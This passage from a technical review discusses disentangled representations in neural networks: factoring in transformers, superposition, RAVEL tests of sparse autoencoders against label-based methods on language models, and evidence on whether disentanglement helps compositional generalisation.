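Shai and colleagues used noisy data to test whether transformers favour separate factors even when this makes their predictions less accurate. They trained models on data in which between 0.1 and 50 per cent of tokens were random. At every noise level, the representation first shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5 per cent noise, it stayed near 10. With more noise, it slowly expanded and the predictions improved, but even at 50 per cent it remained closer to the factored form than to the joint one.

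Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring, but the order of learning may have a simpler explanation. Neural networks often learn first whatever improves their predictions most. The separate estimates probably provide most of that improvement, and the correlations between factors add smaller corrections. A transformer would then learn in the same order without any preference for factoring. The measure also ignores the weakest 5 per cent of the variation, which could contain some information about those correlations.

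The effect also appeared in recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and update a single vector. A small one also needed about 10 dimensions. One twice as wide needed 16, so its tendency to separate the factors was weaker, though 16 is still far below the joint prediction.

### What small synthetic data can show

These experiments are strong evidence that next-token prediction alone can produce disentangled representations. The researchers worked out in advance the number of dimensions and the shape of each factor's estimates, which is impossible with ordinary text. The result fits the looser definition of disentanglement, in which each factor has its own subspace, but doesn't show whether single units represent separate factors.

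This result doesn't contradict the theorem that factors can't be identified from unlabelled images alone, because sequences also contain information about how the factors change over time. The researchers used the known factors to locate the subspaces, and they acknowledge that finding such subspaces without this knowledge will require new tools.

The experiments can't show that language has factors of this kind. In the synthetic data, all five factors were active at every step, and every combination of symbols had its own token. A real text may involve a vast number of properties, most of them irrelevant to any given word. Shai and colleagues argue that large models should be under even more pressure to represent factors separately, because a joint representation of so many properties would never fit in the model. This is plausible, but experiments on small models can't confirm it.

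### Superposition

Large language models, however, are usually thought to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions. This is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues studied in toy models in 2022. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap, but the overlap causes little interference if only a few features are active at a time.

For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

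$$A=(1,0), \qquad B=(-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

To read a feature, the network multiplies the current vector by that feature's direction, number by number, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. If only A is active, the network correctly reads A, B and C as 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the network reads each as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

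The factored picture assumes a modest number of factors, with the network always having some estimate of each, while superposition assumes a very large number of features, most of them absent at any moment. In both pictures, networks store properties along directions or in subspaces rather than in single units.

Both could also be true of the same model. Properties that always matter might have their own perpendicular subspaces, while rare ones share subspaces. Directions can also overlap within a factor's subspace, but for a different reason. In Shai and colleagues' models, this overlap means two contexts lead to similar predictions, so it would remain even if the network had spare dimensions.

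### Changing a city's country but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether real language models separate properties. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has several attributes, which for cities are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose we want to find where a model stores the continent of a city. The test has two parts:

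1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copy the supposed continent part of Tokyo's vector into the vector for Paris. When asked for the continent of Paris, the model should now answer "Asia".
2. Make the same change and ask which language people in Paris speak. The model should still answer "French".

The cause score is the share of successes in the first part, and the isolation score is the share in the second. The disentanglement score is their average. Scores near 50 per cent are poor, because leaving the model alone would get about the same. Nothing would change, which is the wrong result in the first part and the right one in the second.

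Huang and colleagues tested methods on Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from examples of how the answer should change after a swap. Their new version, multi-task DAS, also learns from examples of answers that should stay the same. The table gives disentanglement scores for entities or prompts that were not used in training:

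| Method | Labels used to learn the directions | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Swap selected single units | Correct answers after swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Correct answers after swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Correct answers after swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

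Some attributes, such as language and continent, could be changed independently, but country and language could not, and neither could latitude and longitude. All five methods that learned from labels had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model.

Perfect isolation would be odd for some pairs of attributes. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, so a model with consistent knowledge should change both answers. Country and continent are not strictly separate factors, because the country determines the continent. A low score can therefore mean that the method failed, that the model mixes the attributes, or that the attributes are linked in the world.

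Separation also increased with depth. For a city's country, the isolation score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score was highest.

### Sparse autoencoders against methods that use labels

Labels limit a search to properties that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels for its training. It takes a vector x from inside the language model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers h, most of them zero, and reconstructs x from that list:

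$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E), \qquad \hat x=W_D h+b_D.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j,$$

where λ sets the penalty on the size of the active numbers. Each column of W_D is a direction in the model's vector space, and researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one feature. The β-VAE also penalises its code, but it has few units and penalises the information in them. The sparse autoencoder in the RAVEL experiment had 16,384 units for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

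Its score of under 50 was weak, but the method has improved since 2024, and so have the comparisons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used public sparse autoencoders and the same labelled procedure to choose which sparse features or single units to swap. These are the results for cities in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
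|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Selected single units | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Swap the whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

The sparse autoencoder's features were no better than the model's own units, and the pattern was similar in Llama-3.1 8B. DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions from the kind of swap that the test uses, but the comparison between the sparse features and the model's own units is fair.

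*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn coarse and fine features together, did best on RAVEL. Most other types did worse across the benchmark's tests of disentanglement as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 units. The researchers suspect that larger autoencoders split one property into many narrow features. For comparison, they trained a version of multi-task DAS, which scored 0.87 on RAVEL.

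Results from 2026 remain below that. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.706 for a widely used sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2 2B. An autoencoder in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.717 on the same layer of the same model. Doing nothing scores about 0.5 on this scale, so both results show real but partial separation. They can't be compared directly with the 48.6 from 2024, because the language model, the entities and the way of choosing features all changed.

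The scores are fairly stable. When Chanin repeated the RAVEL test on one autoencoder with different random seeds, the disentanglement score varied by only about 0.001. But Chanin couldn't check whether a higher score means that an autoencoder has found more of the true features, because that requires synthetic data with known features, and RAVEL works only on a real language model.

Methods that use labels have also advanced. *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to automate the search for the right features, though it still needs examples of what each swap should do. Even the sparse autoencoder scores depend on labels, because someone has to choose which features to swap. Without labels, a sparse autoencoder gives a list of candidate directions but doesn't show which one represents the country.

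### Do sparse autoencoders inherit the problem of unlabelled data?

Huang and colleagues link the weak results of PCA and sparse autoencoders to Locatello and colleagues' work on learning without labels. The link is reasonable, but the impossibility theorem from that work doesn't apply directly, because sparse autoencoders add the assumption that only a few features are active at a time.

Assuming that features are sparse can be enough to identify them. If a red square has the code (1, 0) and a blue circle has the code (0, 1), rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both numbers nonzero for both objects, so a preference for sparsity rules out the rotation. According to Barez and colleagues, the features are identifiable in classical versions of the problem if their directions are close enough to perpendicular.

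Language models probably don't meet that condition. In the earlier example of superposition, A and B together gave the vector (0.5, 0.87). If the network also had a fourth feature in exactly that direction, the vector could mean either "A and B" or the fourth feature alone. A sparse autoencoder would tend to represent it as the single feature, even if A and B had produced it.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong features when some properties imply others. Everything red is coloured, so a faithful code for a red object would activate both "red" and "coloured". Suppose each feature has strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The strengths then sum to 2. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the vector equally well with a strength of only √2, about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore does better with one feature for red objects and another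 for objects that are coloured but not red.

Researchers call this feature absorption. It could affect RAVEL because India implies Asia, and a feature for Asia that doesn't activate on Indian cities would work poorly for changing the continent the model assigns to them. But absorption doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since the training method in *C2R* (2026) reduced both absorption and splitting yet left the RAVEL score about the same.

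Properties that always occur together are even harder to separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that learns only by reconstructing the vectors can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The learned features also differ between training runs, which is another sign that the data don't determine them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent appeared in both runs. They recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the vector space, not as a definitive list of what the model uses. Locatello and colleagues' VAEs similarly depended on the random start.

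Sparse autoencoders thus have a milder form of the problem. Their assumption of sparsity rules out many wrong answers, but it has to fit the model. It would not fit the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained, which estimate every factor at every step. Each estimate moves around a two-dimensional subspace and is rarely zero, so a sparse code might split it into many features. Shai and colleagues suggest that such subspaces may explain why some sparse autoencoder features are active most of the time.

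Another approach is to change the language model instead of the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a model while holding a sparse autoencoder fixed, so that the model's vectors become sparse combinations of features with nearly perpendicular directions. This makes the features much easier to identify, and the model largely keeps its performance. But the features belong to the fine-tuned model, and the original may have stored the same properties differently.

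## Do disentangled representations help a model handle new combinations?

Suppose a model's training data contains green squares, red squares and red stars, but no green stars. If the model codes colour and shape separately, it should still recognise a green star, because it has learned to code both green and stars. This ability is called compositional generalisation, and it was one of the main reasons researchers wanted disentangled codes.

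*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) states the argument in terms of probability. If the three kinds of object are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each combination gives a green star a probability of 0. A model that learns colour and shape separately gives green and star a probability of 1/3 each, so it gives a green star a probability of 1/9.

The evidence is mixed, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalization unclear. Part of the confusion is that people make three different claims: that disentanglement merely accompanies success on new combinations, that it is necessary for success, or that it is sufficient. Researchers tested the third claim first because it was the original promise of disentanglement.

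### Is a disentangled code enough?

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained a plain VAE, two β-VAEs and three FactorVAEs on dSprites, but left some combinations of factors out of the training images. The models then had to reconstruct the missing images. For an easy test, the researchers divided each of the five factors into three ranges and left out one of the 243 resulting combinations, ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner. For a harder test, they left out every square in the right half of the image. The training images still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

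All the models, including the entangled ones, passed the easy test and failed the harder one. The entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. The models also failed on 3D Shapes, a set of coloured scenes, when training had left out oblong objects in half of the colours. They occasionally succeeded with cyan, which is close to the green they had trained on, but did worse with magenta. This suggests they relied on similarity to the training images instead of combining a shape with a colour.

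None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder without an encoder and gave it the true factor values. The decoder still couldn't draw the missing squares. This is the clearest result in the study because imperfect disentanglement can't explain it.

They also tried a task that requires recombining factors. A network received two images and had to redraw the first with one property taken from the second, such as its shape. This produced highly disentangled codes, but the results followed the same pattern (lower errors are better):

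| Left out of training | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single combination | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Part of a factor's range | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The last row tests values that never appeared in training, so separate codes offer no obvious help there.

According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), this study and another of VAEs found no relation, or even an inverse relation, between disentanglement and compositional generalisation.

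### Was the decoder at fault?

The 2021 study judged the models by the images they drew. A defender of disentangled codes could reply that the encoder coded the new images correctly but the decoder failed to draw them, so the codes might still be useful for other tasks.

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the codes that the encoders produced. They used the same recombination task and selected models with very high disentanglement scores, typically above 0.95. When such a model received a square on the right, its encoder produced a code that overlapped with the codes of training images instead of the expected code. The model's drawing usually had the right position but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse.

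Two further tests removed the decoder's influence. In one, the researchers trained an encoder by itself to output the true factor values. In the other, they trained a whole model on all the images, froze its decoder, and retrained only the encoder with some combinations missing. Both encoders misplaced the new combinations.

If an encoder codes a square as an ellipse when the square moves to the right, its code mixes shape and position for that image. The encoders scored high on the disentanglement metrics because the metrics covered only the combinations in training. The encoders had learned a code that was disentangled for familiar images but not for new ones.

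The type of combination also mattered. The models succeeded when training left out certain pairings of floor and wall colour, and when it left out cylinders and spheres on a salmon background. In these cases the two factors affect different pixels, so a network can learn each one from its own part of the image. Shape and position, however, together determine whether a given pixel is white, so a network has to learn how they interact.

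This helps to explain why Watters and colleagues had earlier found that a different type of decoder, which also improved disentanglement, could handle circles in the middle of the image after training without any there. Montero and colleagues replicated this result. But the model failed when they used triangles and squares and left only the squares in the middle out of training.

### When is it enough?

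Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, studied the decoder's failure in a simpler setting. Their network received two coordinates, x and y, through separate inputs and had to draw a blurred spot at that point. The training data included every value of x and every value of y, but no spots inside a square region.

When given the coordinates of a spot in that region, the network typically drew several spots at once, combining training images that had the right x with others that had the right y. The inputs were perfectly disentangled, but later layers had mixed x and y.

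Liang and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. The first made the network turn each coordinate into its own image-sized pattern, with penalties that kept the patterns simple. The second added images of single stripes to the training data, with a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y.

Stripes help because a spot lies where a vertical and a horizontal stripe cross. If every pixel on a stripe has the value 1, adding the two stripes gives 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere on them. Subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the crossing. A network trained on stripes alone drew a cross in the missing region. After some training on spots from outside that region, it drew spots inside it too.

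Adding stripes to the training data also greatly reduced the number of images needed. For images N pixels wide, that number grew as N³ with spots alone and as N with both stripes and spots, so doubling the width required about eight times as many images in the first case and twice as many in the second. The task is very simple, and Liang and colleagues don't claim that the same remedies will work everywhere. But their results show that the training data and the rest of the network can determine whether a disentangled code helps.

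*Independent Density Estimation* (2025) presents a method for choosing the image that matches a description. The method assumes that the numbers in each image's code represent separate properties. With disentangled codes, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on unseen combinations in two datasets. When the researchers rotated the codes, accuracy fell as the angle approached 45 degrees and recovered towards 90, where the rotation swaps two axes and each property has its own number again. Disentangled codes were enough to handle new combinations in this case because the researchers had designed the next stage to use them.

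### Do the two go together in trained transformers?

The positive evidence comes mostly from vision transformers. Lepori and colleagues repeated their same-or-different experiments with only 32 of the 256 shape–colour pairs in the training images, so that each shape appeared in just two colours. They then tested the networks on the familiar pairs and on new pairs of familiar shapes and colours. These are the percentages of correct answers:

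| Model | Discrimination, familiar | Discrimination, new | Match-to-sample, familiar | Match-to-sample, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| ImageNet | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 92.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| From scratch | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Lepori and colleagues measured disentanglement in each model by averaging the best accuracy of their colour swaps and the best accuracy of their shape swaps. Models with higher averages did better on both tasks, whether tested on familiar pairs, new pairs, or entirely new shapes and colours.

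The correlation is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it rests on six models for discrimination and five for match-to-sample, and the two that separated shape and colour best also had the most pretraining data. In discrimination, new pairs were no harder than familiar ones for any pretrained model, and only half a point harder for the model trained from scratch, so the differences between models mostly reflect general skill at the task. Match-to-sample is more informative, since CLIP and DINOv2 lost at most 1.7 points on new pairs, while the ImageNet model and DINO lost 8 to 10. MAE did no worse on new pairs than on familiar ones, but its score on familiar pairs was lower to begin with.

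The search for each subspace also used images that could include pairs missing from the network's own training. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between the measure and performance on new pairs is therefore "not extremely surprising". Although these pairs were absent from the fine-tuning data, the pretraining images may have included similar ones.

Uselis and colleagues found a similar correlation in a larger set of pretrained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They trained linear probes on 10 per cent of all combinations in a dataset and tested them on new ones. The better a model's vectors fitted a sum of one part per property, the more accurate the probes were on new combinations. This held on all three datasets and across a wide range of training sizes. An untrained network had a poor fit and low accuracy.

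These results seem to conflict with those from VAEs, including Locatello and colleagues' finding that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably make later learning more efficient. But many of those VAEs were not disentangled, as Lepori and colleagues point out. The tasks also differed. The transformers had to classify or compare objects, while Montero's models had to redraw them, which requires the decoder to compute each pixel from shape and position together.

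### What happens when training rewards separation?

A correlation can't show that separate codes cause better performance. Lepori and colleagues came closer to testing this by training networks from scratch on the 32 pairs with two extra loss terms. The disentanglement loss rewarded storing shape in one half of each object's vectors and colour in the other half, at layer 3. The pipeline loss rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, between objects in layers 6 and 7, and, for match-to-sample, between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

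| Task | Added to training | Familiar pairs (%) | New pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Nothing | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Discrimination | Disentanglement loss | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Discrimination | Pipeline loss | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Match-to-sample | Nothing | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Match-to-sample | Disentanglement loss | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Match-to-sample | Pipeline loss | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Match-to-sample | Both | 94.1 | 77.4 |

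An appendix table in the same paper gives 91.4 per cent instead of 94.1 for match-to-sample with both losses. The conclusion is the same either way, because neither loss helped much by itself on this task.

Encouraging separation clearly helped, but in discrimination the pipeline loss prepared the network better for new pairs, with 92.3 per cent accuracy against 86.1 for the disentanglement loss, even though the pipeline loss is not defined in terms of shape or colour. With the disentanglement loss, accuracy dropped 8.5 points from familiar pairs to new ones. In match-to-sample with both losses, it dropped almost 17 points. As with Montero's encoders, separating the properties of familiar objects does not guarantee that the separation extends to new ones.

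The disentanglement loss also gives the network labels for shape and colour, which ordinary training on these tasks does not provide, so some of the benefit may come from the labels. A control could test this by supplying the same labels without requiring the network to store shape and colour in separate halves.

### Is disentanglement necessary?

Uselis and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They assumed that a model does generalise to new combinations and asked what its code must then look like. Their setting has a fixed encoder and a linear classifier for each property, trained on some of the combinations. They impose three requirements:

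1. Divisibility: the classifiers must be able to represent every combination, so that some vector counts as green and a star, for example.
2. Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifiers must be right on all of them.
3. Stability: the choice of permitted set must not change the probabilities that the classifiers give.

They proved that, for properties with two values and a standard training method, these requirements force the code into a particular form. Each vector must be a sum of one part per property, and changes to different properties must be perpendicular. For colour and shape,

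$$z_{\text{red square}}=u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{square}}, \qquad (u_{\text{red}}-u_{\text{blue}})\cdot(u_{\text{square}}-u_{\text{circle}})=0,$$

and likewise for the other objects.

The proof covers two rules for choosing the training set. The first allows any set containing just over half of the combinations. The second requires one starting combination plus every combination that differs from it in a single property. With ten properties, the training set has 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second. With two properties, it has three of the four under either rule.

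The four coloured shapes from the first section show why the directions must be perpendicular. The slanted code below is also a sum of a colour part and a shape part, but the two directions meet at 45 degrees:

| Object | Plain code | Slanted code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

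The standard training method is gradient descent with a cross-entropy loss. When a straight line can separate the data, this method approaches the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides.

Suppose the red circle is missing from training, and a classifier separates red from blue with the widest possible margin. In the plain code, the boundary is the line where the first number is 0. The red circle's first number is 1, so the classifier correctly labels it red. In the slanted code, the red square is at (2, 1) and the nearest blue object is at (0, 1), so the boundary is the line where the first number is 1. The red circle's first number is 0, so the classifier wrongly labels it blue.

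A linear classifier could classify all four slanted codes correctly by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 for both red objects and −1 for both blue ones. If the blue circle is the missing object, training does find this classifier. Success with the slanted code therefore depends on which object is missing, which violates the requirements.

In general, if the colour boundary must stay the same whichever object is missing, each red object must lie directly opposite the blue object of the same shape, at the same distance from the boundary. The step from red to blue is then the same for squares and circles, so the code is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Changing the shape must not affect the colour score, so the step from square to circle must run parallel to the colour boundary, which makes it perpendicular to the step from red to blue.

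The result requires the factors to have perpendicular directions but not separate units, so both the plain code and the rotated code qualify. This requirement is much closer to the looser definition of disentanglement than to the β-VAE's test of one unit per factor.

Real models only partly fit this form. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, a sum of separate parts, one for each property, explains only about half of the variation in the vectors, although changing different properties moves the vectors in nearly perpendicular directions.

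The proof therefore supports the claim of necessity only for an ideal model that uses linear classifiers and succeeds with every permitted training set. A model can do well on particular new combinations without meeting that standard. The entangled VAEs passed Montero's easy test, and MAE got 94.9 per cent of new pairs right in discrimination even though it separated shape and colour less clearly than CLIP. Montero and colleagues also mention a language study in which both entangled and disentangled codes generalised when the training data was varied enough.

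Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse, that in the same setting a code with this form is enough for the classifiers to get every combination right. The earlier failures don't contradict this, because the theorem assumes that the fixed encoder already gives the missing combinations the right codes, and Montero's encoders did not when shape was combined with position. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, so it doesn't apply to the decoders that received perfect codes and still produced the wrong image.
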